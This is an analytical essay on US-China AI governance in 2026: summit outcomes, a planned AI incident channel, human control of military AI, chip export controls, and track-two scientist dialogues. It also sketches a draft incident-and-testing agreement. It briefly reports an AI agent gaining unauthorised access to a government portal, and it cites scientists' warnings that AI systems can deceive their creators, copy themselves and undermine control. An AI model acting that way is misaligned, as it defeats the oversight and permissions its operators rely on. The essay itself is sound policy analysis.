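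Washington and Beijing each describe AI governance in terms that suit their own position. The United States has the best chips and the strongest models, so it has less to gain from equality. Export controls limit China's access to those chips, and its call for "equal rights" is partly an argument against those controls.

Washington's language on AI has also been more cooperative at times. In 2024 the Biden administration sponsored a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, China sponsored one on helping poorer countries develop AI, and each country supported the other's. But Biden was restricting chip exports to China throughout, so this language did not bring a more cooperative chip policy.

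### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports. The summit set up boards for trade and investment and produced the phrase "strategic stability".

AI became much more prominent before Xi's return visit in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, then called for stricter regulation. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, both governments at first thought such warnings served the other side. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to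 help China catch up. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to keep the United States ahead. They had some reason to, because Amodei wanted cooperation with China but also wanted to keep it from becoming the dominant AI power.

A few days before the summit, the two governments held the first of the year's new series of AI talks, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges at those negotiations "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic praise. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Officials from the two governments had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

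At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control", while Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets this as a sign that China is somewhat open to limits and the US still opposes them. But the 2023 initiative had already asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, so Xi's phrase was not a new offer. He used almost the same words again in November.

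The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against the safety risks of AI. The account does not mention a military agreement or any discussion of "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI.

Trump described the meeting differently. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, though they had not defined "minimum". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation intended to suppress the technology.

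It is unclear whether the new dialogue held a separate session in November, as planned. In October a reporter asked Mao Ning when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she told him to ask the department responsible. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Neither the Chinese account of that meeting nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC the next day, as Reuters reported them, mentions a separate session. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the November exchange. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the plan that way in September.

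### One dialogue with two names

The White House published its summary of the September summit late on 25 September, Washington time, and China published its own within hours. The passages on AI match almost word for word in the texts that Yonhap and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduce.

| | White House | Xinhua's English text |
|---|---|---|
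| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

Trump had recently decided that all American government documents should say "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake (Yonhap). The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, and webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) reports that Trump said the same. But the Chinese list of eight outcomes includes no such agreement, and Xinhua's Chinese version of the list uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

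A reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the American wording the same day. In the Chinese text of the answer, published by CCTV News, the spokesperson said China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects" the American *tifa* (official formulation). The spokesperson did not say whether Xi had agreed to it, and used *rengong zhineng* throughout. According to the translation in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson ended by saying that the parties can exchange views and "seek consensus" as the technology develops, which suggests that they had not yet reached one.

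The matching texts are some evidence of deliberate ambiguity. Officials had probably settled the wording together, so each side likely knew that the other would use its own term. Both leaders also benefited, because Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his term and Xi did not have to change anything.

However, when a text is deliberately ambiguous, both sides usually leave the disputed point alone. The White House instead claimed that China had agreed, which forced the Foreign Ministry to confirm this, deny it or avoid the question. A denial would have embarrassed Trump on the day his guest flew home. The naming looks more like an ordinary disagreement that China chose not to have in public. By "respecting" the American term without adopting it, the ministry saved Trump some face and conceded almost nothing. This is a guess, because Xi may have said something polite in private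 that Trump took as agreement.

The two names are harmless as long as they refer to the same meetings, but they could cause trouble in a clause that requires someone to act. AI researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. If a treaty restricted "SI", the United States could read it as covering all AI, in line with Trump's usage, or later argue that it covered only machines smarter than humans. A simple program that picks out targets in drone footage would be covered under the first reading but not the second. The easiest solution is to define the systems in the text by what they can do and let each government call them what it likes.

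### What is the incident channel for?

Both governments have confirmed they will set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued such steps because they could help stop disputes from escalating. Bessent said the governments would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release.

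Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. A narrow rule wouldn't require the United States to report this to China, because no Chinese system was involved, but a broad rule would require it to tell its main rival about a failure at one of its leading companies.

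The United States and the Soviet Union also took years to resolve this question. Their 1963 agreement created a direct teleprinter link but did not require either side to use it for any particular event. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI channel could develop in the same way, though an AI failure is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion.

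China and the United States also have a poor record of answering each other's calls in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. A government that treats taking a call as a favour may refuse when the call is most needed. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua). The memorandum may help if it includes a duty to answer.

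### Humans in military decisions

The most substantial claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He stated the agreement in at least three ways, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes.
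- SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

The first version is far broader than the others. It would cover a ship's defences automatically shooting down an incoming missile, whereas the third might be met if a general approved an invasion and left the rest to software. None of the three defines "involved", so a person who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could count as involved while having little control.

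*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. China's general position on human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their official summaries. The Lima statement was narrower, but each country can quote it to the other.

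The new understanding might not require either military to change much. American policy already requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. China has also long said that weapons should stay under human control. Agreeing to something both sides already say they support can be a useful start, but it is weak evidence that either would give up a military advantage.

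### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He also argued that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States still could not get as many rare earths and other critical minerals from China as it wanted.

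The meeting went ahead anyway. On 16 November the reporter asked Mao Ning whether the supply-chain agreement would affect it. She criticised exclusive circles, but said of the summit only that the two sides were in touch about it. Bessent likewise said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Keeping AI safety separate from chip controls lets both governments discuss accidents while they compete over hardware. But China regards the controls as a denial of its equal right to develop AI, so it sees the two subjects as connected. The more American officials justify the controls as a safety measure, the harder it will be to persuade China that a shared safety rule isn't another way to keep it behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

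### Is anything here sacred?

"Dominance" and "equal rights" are identity language because they describe what kind of country each government thinks it leads. But a value is sacred in the strict sense only if its holder also refuses to trade it when offered something in return, and most of what the two governments say about AI has not met that condition.

The United States has put a price on part of its technological lead. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and that December he allowed sales of the H200 for 25%. Some members of Congress objected that he was putting a price on national security, which is how people respond to a taboo trade-off. A few American politicians may therefore see the lead as more than an economic asset. But the administration still allowed the sales, and its decision to keep the most advanced chips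 out of China can be explained without sacred values.

China then bought fewer chips than the United States had expected. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said on television that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. This reaction resembles the backfire effect. But in November 2026 Bessent gave a more ordinary explanation for the small number of H200 orders, saying that China wants to build its own chips and not depend on a supplier that could cut it off. If that is the reason, China might have refused the chips even if the offer had been polite.

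Political control over what AI tells people is a better candidate for a sacred value. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites the overthrow of the state. The American plan of 2025 calls for models that protect free speech, and for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. China would probably refuse to allow free discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings in exchange for better chips, though nobody seems to have offered such a deal. The dialogue can avoid the subject, because two countries can report accidents to each other without agreeing on what a chatbot may say about history.

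None of the experiments on sacred values asked Americans or Chinese people about AI, so it is also unknown how many would refuse a limit on it whatever they were offered. The Iranian surveys are a reason to find out, because Iran's government called nuclear energy a national right and some respondents would not give it up for any offer. China already describes the development of AI as a right, and American leaders describe losing the race as a threat to the nation. If enough people in either country come to see a limit on AI as a betrayal, their leaders will find it harder to accept one later, even if those leaders are only bargaining now.

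## Do unofficial dialogues between AI scientists build recognition?

American and Chinese scientists, scholars and former officials were meeting to discuss the dangers of AI long before their governments opened an official dialogue in 2026. Such talks are called **track two**, meaning unofficial dialogue between experts from states in dispute. In track one, governments negotiate formally, and in track 1.5, officials take part unofficially. Participants in track two can show the other side respect more easily because they do not speak for a state, but for the same reason their respect may mean little to a government.

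### How track two works

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran problem-solving workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s on. He typically brought together three to six influential people from each side, such as politicians, journalists and former officers, for a few days in private. They promised not to quote each other afterwards and did not have to sign an agreement. Each side explained its needs and fears until the other understood them. The participants then looked together for solutions that met both sides' needs, and discussed what would stop their leaders from accepting them.

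Kelman wanted participants to change their minds and then influence politics at home, but he recognised that these aims can conflict, because someone who grows close to the other side may lose credibility with their own. He therefore wanted participants near the political mainstream, and did not want them to become too friendly with the other side.

Kelman argued that two decades of his workshops helped prepare the way for the 1993 Oslo accords, partly because some participants later became negotiators or advisers. The Oslo talks also began unofficially. In January 1993, the month Israel lifted its legal ban on contact with the PLO, two Israeli academics met PLO officials in Norway. Israel didn't send officials until May. Oslo is good evidence that a deniable channel can lead to formal recognition, but weaker evidence that Kelman's workshops helped, because he chose people who were already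 likely to become influential.

R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in a US-China dialogue, makes a more practical case for track two dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion, so outsiders can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He thinks such dialogue requires mutual interest rather than trust.

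### Pugwash

The best-known historical model is Pugwash, a series of conferences named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in 1957. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. By December, Khrushchev had offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations. Their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so it did not need the stations.

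Pugwash may have mattered more for the 1972 treaty on missile defences. At a conference in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. Soviet participants were sceptical, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for missile defences to President Lyndon Johnson, but five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists brought the Americans' argument home, and that in such a centralised state a few well-placed people could change policy once leaders would listen. But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to change their minds, because missile defences were expensive and unreliable.

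### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI researchers and governance experts, mostly from China and the West. In one statement, participants credited scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War with helping to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe". The table summarises the four meetings listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

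| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Global coordination | Registration of powerful models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | A ban on systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
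| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI | Safety tests before and after release, red lines that an international body helps to verify, and systems that are safe by design |

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing winner, signed the Beijing statement, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The share of signatories who worked at Chinese institutions grew from four of 19 for the first statement to nearly half of about 30 in Shanghai.

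The proposals also became more specific. In Venice the signatories suggested that countries could restrict market access to those that complied with global standards, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists also came to describe the danger as less hypothetical. In Beijing they wanted to ban systems that could deceive their creators. Sixteen months later, in Shanghai, they said some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control.

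IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but the Shanghai statement is the latest on its list. Scientists from China and the West also met in May 2026 at an exchange on AI safety research that Singapore hosted. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2026) names contributors from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a narrower dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Fu Ying led it with John Allen, a retired general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, according to the South China Morning Post. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026.

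The participants realised early on that they needed a glossary to understand exactly what the other side meant. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the participants compared the two governments' published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" instead of negotiating shared ones. Kissinger and Zhou had similarly set out their disagreements side by side in 1972.

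Xiao Qian, who has taken part from the beginning, says in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the experts built understanding and trust among themselves, but that tension between the two countries limited their progress.

### What participants recognise

In these dialogues, each side acknowledges that the other's scientists are worth listening to, that both countries face the same dangers, and that both should help write the rules. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua hopes this could reframe the two countries as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. Writing the rules together matters because many Chinese experts do not want to adopt rules written by others. In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that China would not accept "being folded passively"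 into frameworks that the United States defined alone.

The dialogues leave out much of what the governments disagree about. IDAIS's summaries of its four statements do not mention chip controls or China's "equal rights" to develop AI. A track-two participant writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that American experts mainly want to discuss catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, while Chinese policymakers and companies care more about chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some Chinese experts also ask why a country without a national AI law should lead the conversation on safety. If this is right, the IDAIS agenda is closer to the American one. The dialogues recognize Chinese scientists as experts without giving their government much of the recognition it asks for.

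It is also unclear how much the meetings change participants' views of each other. The same writer was impressed by how well some Americans understood Chinese policy, but this is one person's impression. A better test would be to survey participants before and after a meeting and compare them with similar experts who did not attend.

### Did the dialogues influence governments?

The most promising case is the understanding Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders did not rule out using AI to detect an attack or advise a president, and they did not agree on any way to verify the understanding. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) describes it more broadly, as an agreement to limit AI in nuclear control systems.

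The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same position by spring 2024. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, later said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary (Brookings).

The American government did not need to get the idea from the experts, because it had committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear strategy. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, credits the official talks in Geneva that month. The unofficial dialogues could still have helped China decide, perhaps because Chinese participants assured officials that the principle was harmless. That is plausible, given Fu Ying's connections, but the public evidence shows only that the experts agreed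 first.

The principle was also easy for both governments to accept. In Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), nine months before Lima, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called such a commitment "not a huge sacrifice" but "meaningful symbolism".

The evidence for IDAIS is similarly thin. Two months after the Beijing statement on red lines, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define which AI risks they would consider intolerable. One was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the statement. That link is slightly better evidence than timing alone, but the British and South Korean governments organised the pledge, and most of the companies had no representative among the signatories.

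In Venice, the signatories urged states to support AI safety institutes. A few months later, leading Chinese institutions launched an association they presented as China's counterpart to these institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). But the United States, Britain and Japan already had institutes, so China had an obvious reason to want one even without the Venice appeal.

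In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" over AI, in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thinks Xi's explicit reference to loss of control is new. The IDAIS scientists had given a similar warning a year earlier. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton had also discussed safety privately with Chinese officials.

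However, China's 2023 initiative called for human control of AI about two weeks before the first IDAIS meeting. Xi could also have heard the warning from Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and is not an IDAIS signatory. The speech shows that Xi now shares some of the scientists' concerns, but not that he got them from IDAIS.

### Do the participants already agree?

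Scientists who worry about AI are the most likely to attend a meeting on its dangers, and many of them attend repeatedly. Their statements may therefore record existing agreement instead of creating it.

A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders suggests that finding existing agreement can still be useful. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, in which more than 100 people took part between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one. Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers.

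The researchers then looked for answers that appealed to every group. One measure scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least, so an answer with 95% support in one group and 60% in another would rank below one with 80% in both. A language model turned the most widely supported answers into short statements, which human experts reviewed before the participants voted again. The process produced five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, all with at least 84% support in each group.

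That is a lot of agreement in the middle of a war, but the participants already worked for peace, so it is little evidence of what moral absolutists would accept. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research, and they had no comparison group to test whether their method worked better than an ordinary meeting. Like IDAIS, the project shows what moderates on both sides can say together, which is useful to leaders who want a deal but may not persuade those who don't.

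### Are the Chinese participants independent?

Chinese participants are not fully independent of the state. Fu Ying is a former senior official, and two signatories of the Shanghai statement work at an academy under China's industry ministry. They are unlikely to sign anything their government strongly opposes.

The usual reply is that these connections let them carry ideas home, as Evangelista argues for Soviet scientists. The Americans have connections too, since Kahl is a former undersecretary of defence. This reply is fairly convincing. A Chinese participant's signature may be weak evidence of their private beliefs, but it is better evidence of what the Chinese government will tolerate, which is more useful to a negotiator.

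Well-connected participants may also know things they should not share. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that these meetings could reveal military capabilities that governments want to keep secret. Some Chinese experts similarly fear that joint safety tests could become a cover for gathering intelligence (Geopolitechs).

### Does goodwill reach decision-makers?

Experts who attend track two dialogues may have little influence on policy. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, researchers in these dialogues have little contact with the people who brief Congress on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models often lack authority, and those with authority lack that expertise.

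When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already been holding their own dialogue for more than four years. Yet Ryan Hass, a former American official who takes part in that dialogue, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. American officials reportedly complained that China had sent mostly diplomats and policy generalists, while the Chinese side criticised American technology restrictions.

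Edelman replies that track two can give governments better ideas, which they are free to use or ignore. The principle of human control over nuclear weapons fits this modest aim, but leaders still have to want the ideas. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, says in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that a "green light from the top" in China matters even if the official talks are limited at first.

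An article published by Tsinghua CISS similarly notes that IDAIS and other unofficial dialogues have already covered many of the technical issues, and concludes that the main obstacle is political. It advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions before official talks. The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting.

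## How could these techniques serve an agreement on advanced AI?

A government may refuse a proposed limit on advanced AI because it fears a stronger enemy, wants the income, resents being treated as second-rate, or sees the issue as a matter of principle. Recognition and reframing can help in the last two cases, but they can do little to persuade a government that thinks it would lose a war if it signed.

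### What lies behind each refusal?

Negotiators can often identify the reason for a refusal by asking what would change the other side's answer. Better inspections would reassure a government that fears cheating, and a higher price would satisfy one that wants money. A government concerned about status might accept the same duty if its own experts had helped write it. If nothing would change the answer, the refusal may rest on a sacred value.

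The table applies this test to five issues between the United States and China. It relies on public statements, so it may miss reasons that officials keep to themselves.

| Issue | Main reason for resistance | Other reasons | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Security: fear of falling behind | Status: Chinese fear of permanent second place | Equal limits that both sides can verify |
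| Inspection | Security: fear of spying | Status: Chinese dislike of one-sided rules | Narrow inspections in both countries |
| Chip access | Security on both sides | Money for chip companies; status in China | Supply terms that both sides trust |
| Military use | Security | A sacred commitment, for people who think machines must never decide to kill | Exact rules on human approval |
| Who leads | Status | Security, if the leader could dominate the other | Equal standing in writing the rules |

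Security concerns probably explain most of the resistance to an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that states are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that a country's incentives also depend on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, which the paper estimates at about seven months. If they accepted a limit, the leader might give up its advantage and the rival might give up its chance to catch up.

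Concerns about status also make China wary of agreements. In *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, the arms control specialist Tong Zhao says Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. Foreign powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China in the 19th century, and officials still worry about deals that could lock the country into second-tier status.

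China may have two reasons to object to American conditions on chip sales. The United States takes a share of the revenue from some sales to China and, since January 2026, has required sellers to send those chips through its territory for testing. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese fear that someone could tamper with the chips on the way. Accepting the conditions could also mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. Independent testing might ease the fear of tampering but would not remove the objection to American authority.

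Leadership in AI is the hardest issue to classify. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He was more likely exaggerating a security concern than expressing a sacred value, despite how the warning sounds, because he was also preparing to negotiate with China.

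### A draft agreement on incidents and testing

Incident reporting and testing are a good place to start because neither the United States nor China would have to stop building anything. The two governments have already agreed to set up an incident channel, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not publicly explained who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

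A draft agreement could fill these gaps as follows. The numbers are placeholders.

| Question | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Any model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and any later version of it |
| Which incidents? | A model enters someone else's computer system without permission, copies itself outside its developer's control, or helps to attack essential services |
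| How quickly? | A first notice within 24 hours of the government learning of the incident, and a written account within 15 days |
| Who answers? | A named office in each capital, which must acknowledge a notice within an hour |
| Which tests? | An agreed set, run before release, on cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-copying |
| What do the governments share? | Test methods and scores, but not the model itself or any dangerous answers |
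| Who checks? | Each side can repeat the tests on the other's released models, and observe four tests a year on unreleased ones |
| What if one side suspects a breach? | Experts from both countries meet within seven days |

Under these rules, the United States would have had to tell China about the OpenAI agent's June 2026 intrusion into an Australian government portal. American officials might prefer a narrower rule. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal to report incidents that threaten national security. That would be easier to sign, but each government would probably decide for itself what threatened national security, so it could avoid reporting almost anything.

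The checks would also be less equal than they look. Americans can download and test many of the best Chinese models, but the leading American models run on their developers' servers, so Chinese testers would need supervised access. Unreported incidents would be harder to detect than false test scores, and some might never be discovered.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario with a more extreme imbalance, in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. To avoid war, the United States lets China verify that American AI development is slowing, while China accepts little monitoring in return. China might also get older American models or a share of the economic gains.

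### Chips or recognition?

As a material inducement, the United States might license the sale of another 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips a year to Chinese companies that followed the rules. Nvidia would probably welcome this, but both governments would face objections.

Many American officials would see exchanging chips for safety commitments as selling an advantage. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any such deal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and then surpass.

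In China, the offer could make safety look like a favour to Washington, and it might also be worth little. By May, the United States had reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to around ten Chinese companies, or about 750,000 in total. According to a Fudan University article, Nvidia had not delivered any of them by the time the article appeared. Orders were still scarce in November. A larger quota will not persuade China if it does not want chips on American terms.

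In a version of the agreement with recognition terms, the preamble would describe the United States and China as sovereign equals with a shared responsibility to prevent AI accidents. Every duty would apply to both countries. A committee with one American and one Chinese chair would write the tests and publish them in English and Chinese under its members' names.

Joint authorship would acknowledge real expertise. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. American and Chinese scientists have also worked together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that China has been American researchers' largest foreign collaborator since 2017, although Americans do most AI safety research without foreign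 co-authors.

Some American officials would dislike drafting the text jointly with China. In May Bessent talked of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and rolling them out to the world. Members of Congress might also object to calling China an equal in a field where the United States is ahead. The preamble could address this objection by limiting equality to sovereignty and the duties in the agreement. It should leave out "respect" and "core interests", because China could later cite either term against American policy on Taiwan.

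Chinese critics might see the preamble as a token substitute for access to chips. Some also suspect that Americans ask for safety data as a ruse to obtain Chinese technology. A preamble that treats the two countries as equals would not reassure them, and the limits on what the governments share would do more to address their suspicion. Other countries might complain that two powers were writing rules for everyone, which would be awkward for China because it officially opposes exclusive groups.

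The recognition version seems the better starting point, mainly because the chip version would provoke security objections in both countries. But this judgement is about one modest agreement, and does not imply that recognition could persuade either country to stop training more powerful models.

### Humans stay in control

A limit may be easier to accept if both governments can present it as a defence of their own values. The value they most likely share is that humans must stay in control of AI. Xi Jinping has repeatedly endorsed it, and Bessent spoke in November of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times). A leader who accepted a limit for this reason could say the country was refusing to hand power to a machine, rather than giving in to a rival.

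On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed making human control the basis of an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he fears that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The proposal has four guardrails:

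- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The draft agreement would put parts of the second and third guardrails into practice between the United States and China. The first and fourth are closer to aims than duties. "What people want" does not specify which people, and Washington and Beijing would answer that question very differently.

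The parties to an AI agreement may not need to agree on why humans should stay in control. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the parties accept the same results for different reasons. Americans might support human control to protect individual freedom, while the Chinese government might support it to protect public order and the Communist Party's authority. Both could still require a named person to approve every training run in which an AI system designs its successor.

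The British government would have to keep its own reasons out of the text. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, and China is unlikely to sign an agreement containing that phrase.

Even a short sentence on human control can take a long time to negotiate. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that China and the United States needed more than a year to agree in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China did not want to be seen to differ from Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

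Britain is presenting itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has some claim to the role, because China signed the declaration on AI risks at the 2023 summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. But Britain is also a close American ally, and the United States may be harder to persuade than China. Eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). The G20 works by consensus, so an American refusal alone would block the Compact.

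### Existing research

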